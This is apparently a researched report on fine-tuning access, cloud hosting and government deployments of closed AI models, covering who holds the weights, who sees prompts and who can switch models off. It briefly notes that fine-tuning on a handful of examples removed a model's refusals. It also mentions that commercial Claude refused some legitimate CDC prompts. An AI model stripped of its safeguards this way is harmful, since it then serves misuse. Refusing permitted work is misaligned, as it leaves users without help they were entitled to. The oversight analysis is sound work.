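Anthropic has offered much less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed only one tunable Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model was old and small by Anthropic's standards, and customers could tune it only through Amazon's Bedrock service. Google let customers tune five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its best models and the one the institute compared with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI, by contrast, limited GPT-5 tuning to a small group. The institute credited both Google and Anthropic with safety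 mitigations but did not describe them. Sawers found that tuning of Gemini and Claude models was still on sale in May 2026, but neither he nor the institute mentioned tuning for any Claude model newer than Claude 3 Haiku.

Amazon's Nova Forge goes beyond the usual upload of example answers by letting customers build a custom model from Amazon's own Nova family for $100,000 a year (Harvey, 2025, *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025*). The customer can run the finished model only on Bedrock and never receives the weights. Harvey wondered whether customers would see the value of training a model they cannot take away. The restriction keeps the model behind Amazon's filters and account controls. The price probably also deters casual misuse, whereas the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues cost less than 20 cents.

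### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026 and from that day refused training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI promised that models customers had already tuned would keep working until it retired the underlying base model.

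That promise will not last long for most customers. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stopped working on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for these models, and its schedule includes no explanation for the shorter period.

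The way hosts build tuned models helps to explain why they disappear with their base models. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the large tables of numbers that make up a model, the tuned version uses

W + BA

where B and A are much thinner tables. Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. If B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns, the correction contains only 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. A host can thus keep one copy of the base model and store a small correction for each customer. But the correction works only with the exact weights it was trained on, so a customer who somehow obtained it would still not have a working model.

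### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI's stated reason was falling demand. In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 "are much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. OpenAI's advice had changed quickly. Its 2025 guide for businesses compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to having it tailored.

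None of the published passages from the email mentions safety. Sawers quotes the commercial reasoning, and a customer who copied other lines into the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* included only the timetable. The timetable also fits a commercial decision better than a safety one. Researchers had been showing since 2023 that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, and a company that urgently wanted to fix that would be unlikely to give its active customers another eight months. OpenAI may still have counted safety as a side benefit, because a service with fewer users is easier to monitor.

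Some customers suspected other motives. One thought OpenAI wanted to save money, and another guessed that it was short of computing power, but neither offered evidence. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money, and carries too much risk, for both sellers and buyers. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize thinks a few companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, while most developers would rather improve the prompts and tools around a model. Voss says these companies have their own machine-learning teams and computing clusters, so they probably work mostly with weights they hold themselves.

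### How Microsoft kept tuning available

In 2025, by contrast, Microsoft extended support for tuned GPT-4o models beyond the retirement of the base model, because some customers could not retrain and test a replacement in the few months left. In February 2026 it also extended training, for existing customers only, and advertised the offer as available "only on Microsoft Foundry", its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) predicted that from April no other provider would let customers tune these two models, and reported that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions.

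The February plan guaranteed training only until the end of September 2026. By June, Microsoft had postponed its dates by six months and scheduled similar extensions for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. The table compares those June dates with OpenAI's current ones.

| Base model | OpenAI shuts down tuned versions | Microsoft ends training, at the earliest | Microsoft shuts down tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
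| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

A customer can therefore still be running a tuned o4-mini on Microsoft's machines almost a year after OpenAI has stopped serving one. New customers cannot tune the model, because Microsoft was due to end training for them when it retired the base models in October 2026. Deprecated models still run but are closed to new customers. For these models, Microsoft treats a subscription as an existing customer only if it has already deployed that particular version, so a new subscription at the same company does not qualify. If Microsoft applies the same test to tuning, the number of eligible subscriptions can only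 fall.

Microsoft was also expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI was preparing to close its own. On 16 April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft let customers train o4-mini from more than 13 of its cloud regions. At its Ignite conference in November, it released a preview of Programmed Training, in which customers write their own training procedure and Microsoft runs the processors (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). If Microsoft opens this to closed models, customers will control far more of the training than they can by uploading a file. Microsoft promotes its service by arguing, in *From model choice to your durable advantage*, that customers' expertise should not deepen their dependence on any one AI lab.

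Microsoft's own checks matter more now that OpenAI no longer runs the training. When a customer pauses a job, for example, Microsoft evaluates the partly trained model for safety before the customer can deploy it. In its guide, Microsoft sets a minimum of ten training examples and tells customers that so few won't noticeably change a model's answers. That is reasonable advice for teaching a model a useful skill, but ten examples were enough to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

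### How far behind the tunable models are

Release dates give a rough measure of the gap between the models that customers can tune and the best closed models. Public indexes of model ability generally score the developers' own versions, so they don't show what a customer's tuned copy can do. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, about 17 months after GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and 13 months after GPT-5 (August 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

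The gap will probably grow. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, and as of June, Microsoft planned to retire it on 6 February 2027. Unless Microsoft extends support for tuned versions of GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI models that customers can tune will then date from April 2025.

Microsoft's own models may be a partial exception. In June 2026, Microsoft offered a private preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, only seven months before Astra. TokenFeed's *Microsoft builds seven models and politely asks Google to move over* reports that developers can fine-tune Microsoft's new models, and that Microsoft claims tuned versions match GPT-5.4 at a tenth of the cost. The evidence is thin, since the comparisons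 are Microsoft's own and TokenFeed is a jokey news site.

A tuned model can also do better on a narrow task than its age suggests. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o tuning, it pointed to Genie, a programming assistant that the company Cosine had built by training GPT-4o on the work of software engineers. Genie set what was then a record score on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix faults in real software.

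Anyone with enough hardware can instead retrain a strong open-weight model, without a provider screening the data or monitoring the result. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that is still true, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are at least as good as the leading closed models of December 2025, which were newer than GPT-5. Closing the remaining tuning services would therefore do little to stop a capable attacker, though it might stop someone who lacks the hardware or skill to train a model without help.

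### Private tuning deals

Public price lists and retirement schedules show what ordinary customers can buy, but large customers can negotiate for more. In April 2024, OpenAI expanded a programme for building custom models with selected organisations. Its GPT-5 tests in 2025 were also by arrangement. OpenAI engineer Wenjie Zi described some of that work with large companies in a talk, *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*. The method, agent reinforcement fine-tuning, lets a model use the customer's software tools during training and rewards it according to the results. It reduced how often a model ran far longer than a task needed. Microsoft launched a version for GPT-5 at its 2025 Ignite conference.

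Large customers may also be able to keep old models running. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date and asks them to contact its sales team. It does not specify whether this covers fine-tuned versions.

The few published figures suggest that access narrows as models get stronger. OpenAI counted thousands of organisations on its fine-tuning service in 2024, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main model on offer, but only dozens in its GPT-5 tests. The figures don't cover contracts that neither side has announced. OpenAI's closure applies to its self-service platform, so it could still agree to tune a GPT-6 model for a large customer without changing its public documents.

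## Cloud companies that run other developers' models

Cloud companies that run a closed model for paying customers have its weights on machines in their own data centres, while customers who fine-tune the model never receive them. As of December 2026, Amazon runs models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Google runs Anthropic's, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's. All three also sell a version of Claude that Anthropic operates itself, which looks much the same to the customer as a model run by the cloud company.

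Developers sell their models through cloud companies to reach those companies' customers. A business that already uses Microsoft's cloud, for example, can pay for Claude on its existing bill and may be able to count the cost towards money it has already agreed to spend there, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

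### Which clouds offer which models

| Cloud service | Model | Operator | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.2 | Amazon | General, November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | GPT-6 Astra | Amazon | General, since 8 September 2026 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | General; the service dates from May 2026 |
| Google Cloud (Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Google | General, November 2026 |
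| Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Claude models | Anthropic | General, since 22 October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not disclosed | Private preview, since 21 October 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft | Limited access at launch, September 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | General, November 2026 |
| Snowflake Cortex AI | GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Private preview, September 2026 |
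| Oracle Cloud | Gemini models | Unclear | On sale |

Most of the Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the company's most capable models and the services that offer them. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud. Its GPT-6 Astra model became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft started offering Astra at about the same time, at first only to members of a limited access programme.

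Cloud companies also get models that most of the public can't use. On 7 April 2026, Google offered Claude Mythos Preview to a select group of its cloud customers (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*). In December, AWS put GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's security model, on Bedrock for eligible customers, and it plans to use the model in its own product for finding flaws in code, according to *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026). So limiting a model to a few customers doesn't necessarily keep its weights with the developer.

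Three entries in the table are unclear about who operates the model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, but neither company says who runs the service day to day. The weights are probably in Google's data centres either way. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, offers Astra "within the secure Snowflake perimeter". That phrase describes where a customer's data goes, so Snowflake might still rely on a larger cloud to run the model. According to Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner*, Oracle was the first large cloud company other than Google to offer Gemini as a managed service. Oracle could be running Gemini itself or passing requests on to Google.

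### Host-operated and developer-operated services

Amazon sells Claude in both ways. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the software that loads the model and answers requests, sets each customer's usage limits, and is the only company that processes the text. On Claude Platform on AWS, which launched in May 2026 according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic does all of this, while Amazon checks the customer's login and sends the bill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic might process requests outside Amazon's cloud for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. For newer workspaces, Anthropic uses Amazon's infrastructure but still operates the service. AWS warns customers that its certifications and audit reports do not cover this service.

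In April 2026, Claude in Microsoft Foundry ran on infrastructure that Anthropic hosted, and a customer asked on Microsoft's help site when it would run on Microsoft's machines in Europe (Sondre (2026), in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). By June, customers could choose between a version hosted by Anthropic and one on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Even in the Azure version, "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor" (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*), meaning that Anthropic runs the trained model and handles data on the customer's behalf. This makes the Azure version different from Bedrock, though the two sound similar.

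Google's cloud has offered both kinds since October. Google Cloud describes the older service as running Claude on the infrastructure of its AI platform, Vertex AI. In the documentation that Sondre quotes, Anthropic promised that it would receive no conversation data from Google's cloud or Bedrock, but excluded Microsoft's cloud from that promise.

#### Who can reach the weights

When the cloud company operates the model, the weights are stored in its accounts and on its machines, and the developer depends on the company's controls to protect them. A developer that operates the model itself on rented machines controls the software that handles the weights. The cloud company still owns the hardware and writes the software that divides it among customers, so it might be able to reach the weights, but only by defeating protections it promises to everyone who rents its machines.

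If the cloud company only handles billing, it may not have the weights, but the developer may be running the model on machines rented from another company. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement to supply Anthropic with capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic runs Claude there, the weights are in SpaceX's buildings even though customers don't buy Claude from SpaceX. A list of the clouds that sell a model can therefore leave out some of the companies that house its weights.

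#### Who sees the prompts

Amazon stores the Bedrock prompts that Anthropic's retention rules cover. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic also requires human review as a condition of offering Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so Amazon's staff may read the stored prompts. Amazon doesn't share them with Anthropic, but Anthropic decides which customers qualify for an exemption from retention.

When Anthropic operates the service, as it does for the Azure version, it processes the prompts itself. On Azure, its automatic safeguards can also send flagged text out of Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic staff to review, InfoQ (2026) reported in July. The article quotes an anonymous Reddit user who said that a big Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry because of these terms. This is only one comment, but it suggests why some customers care who operates a model.

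#### Who can switch the model off

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Amazon may suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer Amazon's questions. Anthropic cannot enter the Bedrock accounts where Amazon runs Claude, so it presumably has to ask Amazon to stop the service and rely on its contract if Amazon refuses. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can stop the service directly, and Amazon could probably block it too, since customers log in through Amazon.

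Claude Fable 5 was unavailable on Bedrock for a time in the summer of 2026. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, announced that the model would return the next day with stronger guardrails, which Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve. Herzog doesn't say which company had withdrawn it. The episode shows that a host can remove and restore a frontier model, at least when it is cooperating with the developer, but not what would happen if they disagreed.

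### How Amazon keeps developers, customers and staff apart

Amazon's public documents describe the controls on Bedrock in some detail, from when a developer hands over a model to when a customer gets an answer.

The first step is to keep each developer's model in a separate AWS account, which nobody can see into from another account unless someone grants access. Amazon sets up a deployment account for each developer that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A user on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quoted an older description in which developers uploaded their models to an "escrow account". Amazon's inference account could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permission to access Amazon's accounts. The developer could therefore deliver a model but could not see what customers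 did with it.

Amazon also encrypts the stored weights. Poolside, a company that develops AI models, says its models are encrypted "at rest" in the deployment account, which means a copy of the stored file would be useless without the key. To run the model, a machine must decrypt the weights and load them into memory, so the remaining controls concern the machines and the people who run them.

Large cloud computers usually serve several customers at once. A program called a hypervisor divides each computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. On a conventional system, an administrator who can log in to the hypervisor may be able to read the memory of every virtual machine. Amazon's Nitro system, introduced in 2017, has a minimal hypervisor that nobody can log in to. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) explains that special cards handle storage and networking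 separately from the main processor, and a security chip guards against unauthorised changes to the machine's built-in software. Administrators use a set of commands that check their identity and record each request. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS person or system has any way to read a virtual machine's memory.

Nitro protects whoever rents a virtual machine from the people who run the underlying hardware. With Bedrock, Amazon runs both the hardware and the virtual machines that hold the weights, and Nitro alone doesn't stop the Bedrock team from logging in to its own virtual machines. Amazon's newer inference engine, Mantle, blocks such logins. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, explains that Amazon left out all the usual remote login tools and that new software must carry a valid signature before it can run.

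Mantle also uses remote attestation, which AWS (2025) had made available to all its customers that September. It works roughly as follows:

1. As a machine starts, a security component records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing any part of that software changes the fingerprint.
2. The component signs the record, so that others can tell it is genuine.
3. Another system compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
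4. If they match, that system can release sensitive material, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

Customers' prompts travel to Mantle in encrypted form. Amazon says that none of its operators can read them there, and neither can the developer.

#### How much the controls prove

These measures make it hard for one dishonest or careless engineer to copy a model. Amazon as a company could still get the weights, because it writes the software, signs the updates and decides which version is approved. Doing so would probably take several people and leave traces in the logs. A developer would be better protected if it held the decryption keys and checked the fingerprints itself, but Amazon doesn't say in its post on Mantle whether developers can do that.

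Most of Amazon's promises are also about customers' data and mention the weights only briefly. Even for data, "zero operator access" has exceptions. Staff who review stored Claude prompts can read some of the text, although they can't log in to the machines that processed it. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised Amazon for starting to store prompts without warning. This was a policy change and didn't depend on a weakness in the hardware.

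Wilson, an Amazon engineer, reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and affirmed all of Amazon's claims about it. The review predates Mantle and the attestation feature that Mantle relies on, so it covers neither. In 2026 Amazon launched a new component that separates virtual machines, along with about 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that the component works as specified (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). This is strong evidence that one customer's virtual machine can't read another's, but much weaker evidence about whether Amazon could read the weights of a model that it runs itself.

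When Google began offering OpenAI models, the models had less protection. In October 2026, Google listed confidential computing, which would keep the weights encrypted in memory, as "coming soon", according to Digital Matters.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has stronger rights to OpenAI's models than a hosting contract would give it. Under an amended agreement the companies announced on 27 April 2026, it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft also plans to keep serving customers' tuned models after OpenAI stops, which suggests it can act with some independence.

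The April agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI can now license its technology to others and sell its products on any cloud. Its products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share, up to a cap, until 2030, regardless of its technological progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, notes that the earlier terms tied these payments to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

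Amazon benefited from the looser terms. Before the April agreement, OpenAI had said it would use a large amount of computing power from Amazon's own chips, and Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Five months later, Amazon was running OpenAI's best model for its customers.

Unless the companies renew their deal, Microsoft would lose its legal right to use OpenAI's models after 2032, but OpenAI would have to rely on Microsoft to delete any copies of the weights it still held. Today's models will probably have little commercial value by then, though OpenAI may still not want them to spread.

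### Unpublished contracts and mixed incentives

The contracts that govern hosting are mostly private. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, a chip lease, two office leases and a scheme for matching employees' donations. Rijo lists no contract for selling Claude through a cloud, although such sales bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out many commercial terms in the agreements it published, which US rules allow for confidential details that are not material to investors. The public therefore can't check whether Anthropic may inspect a host's security, who pays if the weights leak, or what happens to the host's copy when a contract ends.

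Hosts have a good financial reason to protect the weights. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A host that misused a model would also drive away the other developers and businesses that trust it with their data.

The hosts also compete with the developers. Google has Gemini, Microsoft has its MAI models, and in December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights. Ergo is meant for business agents and software engineering, where Claude and GPT models are also strong. Engineers building such models could learn a lot from a rival's weights. Anthropic's spending promises also weaken its position in a dispute with a host, because it would owe the money even if it moved its models elsewhere.

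## Copies run for governments

Governments also use closed models on systems separate from the ordinary commercial cloud. In the best-documented case, a US nuclear weapons laboratory has an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. More commonly, a company runs the model in a data centre reserved for official work, and government staff can only query it. OpenAI says its employees with security clearances can check how the Pentagon uses its models. Anthropic cannot check the Pentagon's use of its models in this way.

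The table covers the deployments with the most public information. Many of the gaps exist because the systems are classified.

| Deployment | Who runs the machines | What the government can do | Can the developer see use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory | Run the machines and query the model; perhaps copy the weights | Unclear; OpenAI reviews some projects |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | Amazon | Query the model | Probably not directly |
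| Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Anthropic's partners | Query the model | No |
| OpenAI models on the Pentagon's classified networks | An unnamed cloud | Query the model | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks | Not disclosed | Query the model and ask for changes to its safety settings | Not disclosed |
| Gemini for Singapore's agencies | Not disclosed | Query the model, probably on local machines with sealed weights | Not if air-gapped |

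### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its o-series reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on US nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for those weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named Microsoft as a partner in the deployment and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, as users. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would move Venado to a classified network.

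OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. OpenAI had released o3 to the public only a month before the delivery, so the laboratory received one of the strongest models of the time. The guards suggest that OpenAI worried about what a thief could do with the files, though it might have guarded encrypted files just as carefully.

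Venado contains 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in August 2025. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. According to Vox, the move to the classified network happened in August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory reported on 28 August that it had happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, o3 was on the machine for about three months before the move. The move cut off some unclassified projects and opened the machine to weapons research, including studies of how plutonium ages.

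Scientists from all three laboratories now query the one known copy of the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it.

#### Who controls the copy

Los Alamos houses Venado, which holds the OpenAI model weights, and operates it as a shared machine for the weapons laboratories. The laboratory's most senior administrators, like those of any host, might be able to read the weights unless OpenAI encrypted them and kept the keys. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has described such an arrangement, so it is not publicly known whether laboratory staff could copy the weights.

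It is also unclear who maintains the model day to day. OpenAI's January 2025 announcement said Microsoft would take part in the deployment but not what it would do, and the laboratory's August announcement didn't mention Microsoft. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), from December, confirmed that OpenAI had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, but not which ones or who maintains them. NNSA (2025) referred to "o-series" models, while the laboratory named o3.

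Venado has no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox, so OpenAI presumably can't change or switch off the model remotely. Someone would probably have to carry in any update, as they did the original. To withdraw the model, OpenAI would need the laboratory to delete it, unless the installation has an undisclosed expiry date. OpenAI and the laboratory have published no terms for updates or withdrawal. If o3 is still the model in use, it is now about 20 months old.

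OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. That gives it some say over which projects use the model, but there is no public sign that it receives the prompts scientists type once a project is approved.

It is also not known whether the laboratory can retrain o3. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI, but doesn't say whether anyone has trained o3 on them. The laboratory could be using them to train separate models.

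In July 2026, NNSA (2026) published plans for two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, both built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The Energy Department and OpenAI signed a memorandum in December 2025 to explore further work together, but it leaves individual projects to later agreements.

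### Government clouds

Most government users use closed models through a cloud company. Amazon and Microsoft have separate data-centre regions for US government work, including some for secret and top secret information. Google also sells a version of its cloud that can run without an outside connection. The Pentagon grades these systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret information, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive work.

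The largest known government service is GenAI.mil, a collection of AI tools for unclassified use that the Pentagon opened to military and civilian staff in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Nearly all of these users can only query a model.

#### Claude Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud

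On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2, its most advanced cybersecurity model, available in Amazon's GovCloud, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Only verified public-sector security teams can use the three models there for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes how account owners apply to the company's verification programme. Approved teams can use Mythos on work covered by US arms-export rules, which they could not do in any other region.

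The model runs on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud, which Amazon says US citizens operate. As elsewhere on Bedrock, Amazon has the weights and Anthropic probably doesn't see the prompts directly, although Anthropic decides who gets access. If Anthropic's retention rules also apply in GovCloud, Amazon keeps the records.

The checks on users matter because the model is useful for attack as well as defence. Organisations in Anthropic's earlier limited programme reported finding at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the company believes would normally have taken a larger team several months.

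#### Secret and top secret networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy their technology at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, described the group as a mixture of open-source efforts, developers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so the agreements do not amount to eight closed models on secret networks. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had permission to operate on classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

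Smaller cloud companies may also become hosts. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for highly sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). If developers supply closed models to this service, another company will have the weights on its machines.

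### Models with different safeguards for government

Safeguards designed for the public can hinder government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

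#### Claude Gov

Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon has used them through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. One partner, the data-analysis company Palantir, brought Claude into the Pentagon's classified work. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses.

The court order compares Claude Gov's safeguards with the commercial model's:

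| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Who can see the results | Anthropic, on services it operates | Not Anthropic |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

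Claude Gov's usage policy has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic cannot enforce the policy technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The risk scores might still help someone notice misuse, but only someone who works for the Pentagon or one of its contractors.

Much of this account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it couldn't interfere with military systems. One statement, quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), ruled out any "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The account is still good evidence, because the Pentagon had strong reasons to challenge it. The Pentagon's case had relied on Anthropic having hidden access to deployed models, and the court found it undisputed that no such access existed.

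Anthropic has no kill switch for Claude Gov, so it can't withdraw the model unless the government cooperates. During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon can also test a model before deploying it, according to an Anthropic court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government therefore has a better chance of learning how the model behaves than Anthropic has of learning how the government uses it.

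It is less clear how the weights of Claude Gov differ from those of commercial Claude. Anthropic calls Claude Gov a dedicated set of models, and the CDC episode implies that they refuse less in at least some areas. But no published test results compare the two, as they do for GPT-6 Astra's ordinary and permissive configurations, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is.

#### OpenAI's classified service

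OpenAI has agreed to give the Pentagon less freedom. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), the company said that its models would run only in the cloud and that it would keep control of their safeguards, including the classifiers. It also ruled out supplying models without safety training or installing any model on devices in the field, such as drones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the government, and the setup would let OpenAI check for itself that nobody was breaking its rules. OpenAI added in March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

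These terms would let the developer see at least some use on a classified network, which Anthropic cannot do. Outsiders cannot check how this works in practice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February. A readable clause confirms that OpenAI engineers can work alongside US forces, including in combatant commands.

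The documents for Google and xAI contained no such section, but they were earlier and more general than OpenAI's classified agreement. The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts covering classified networks, so the absence shows little about what those contracts contain.

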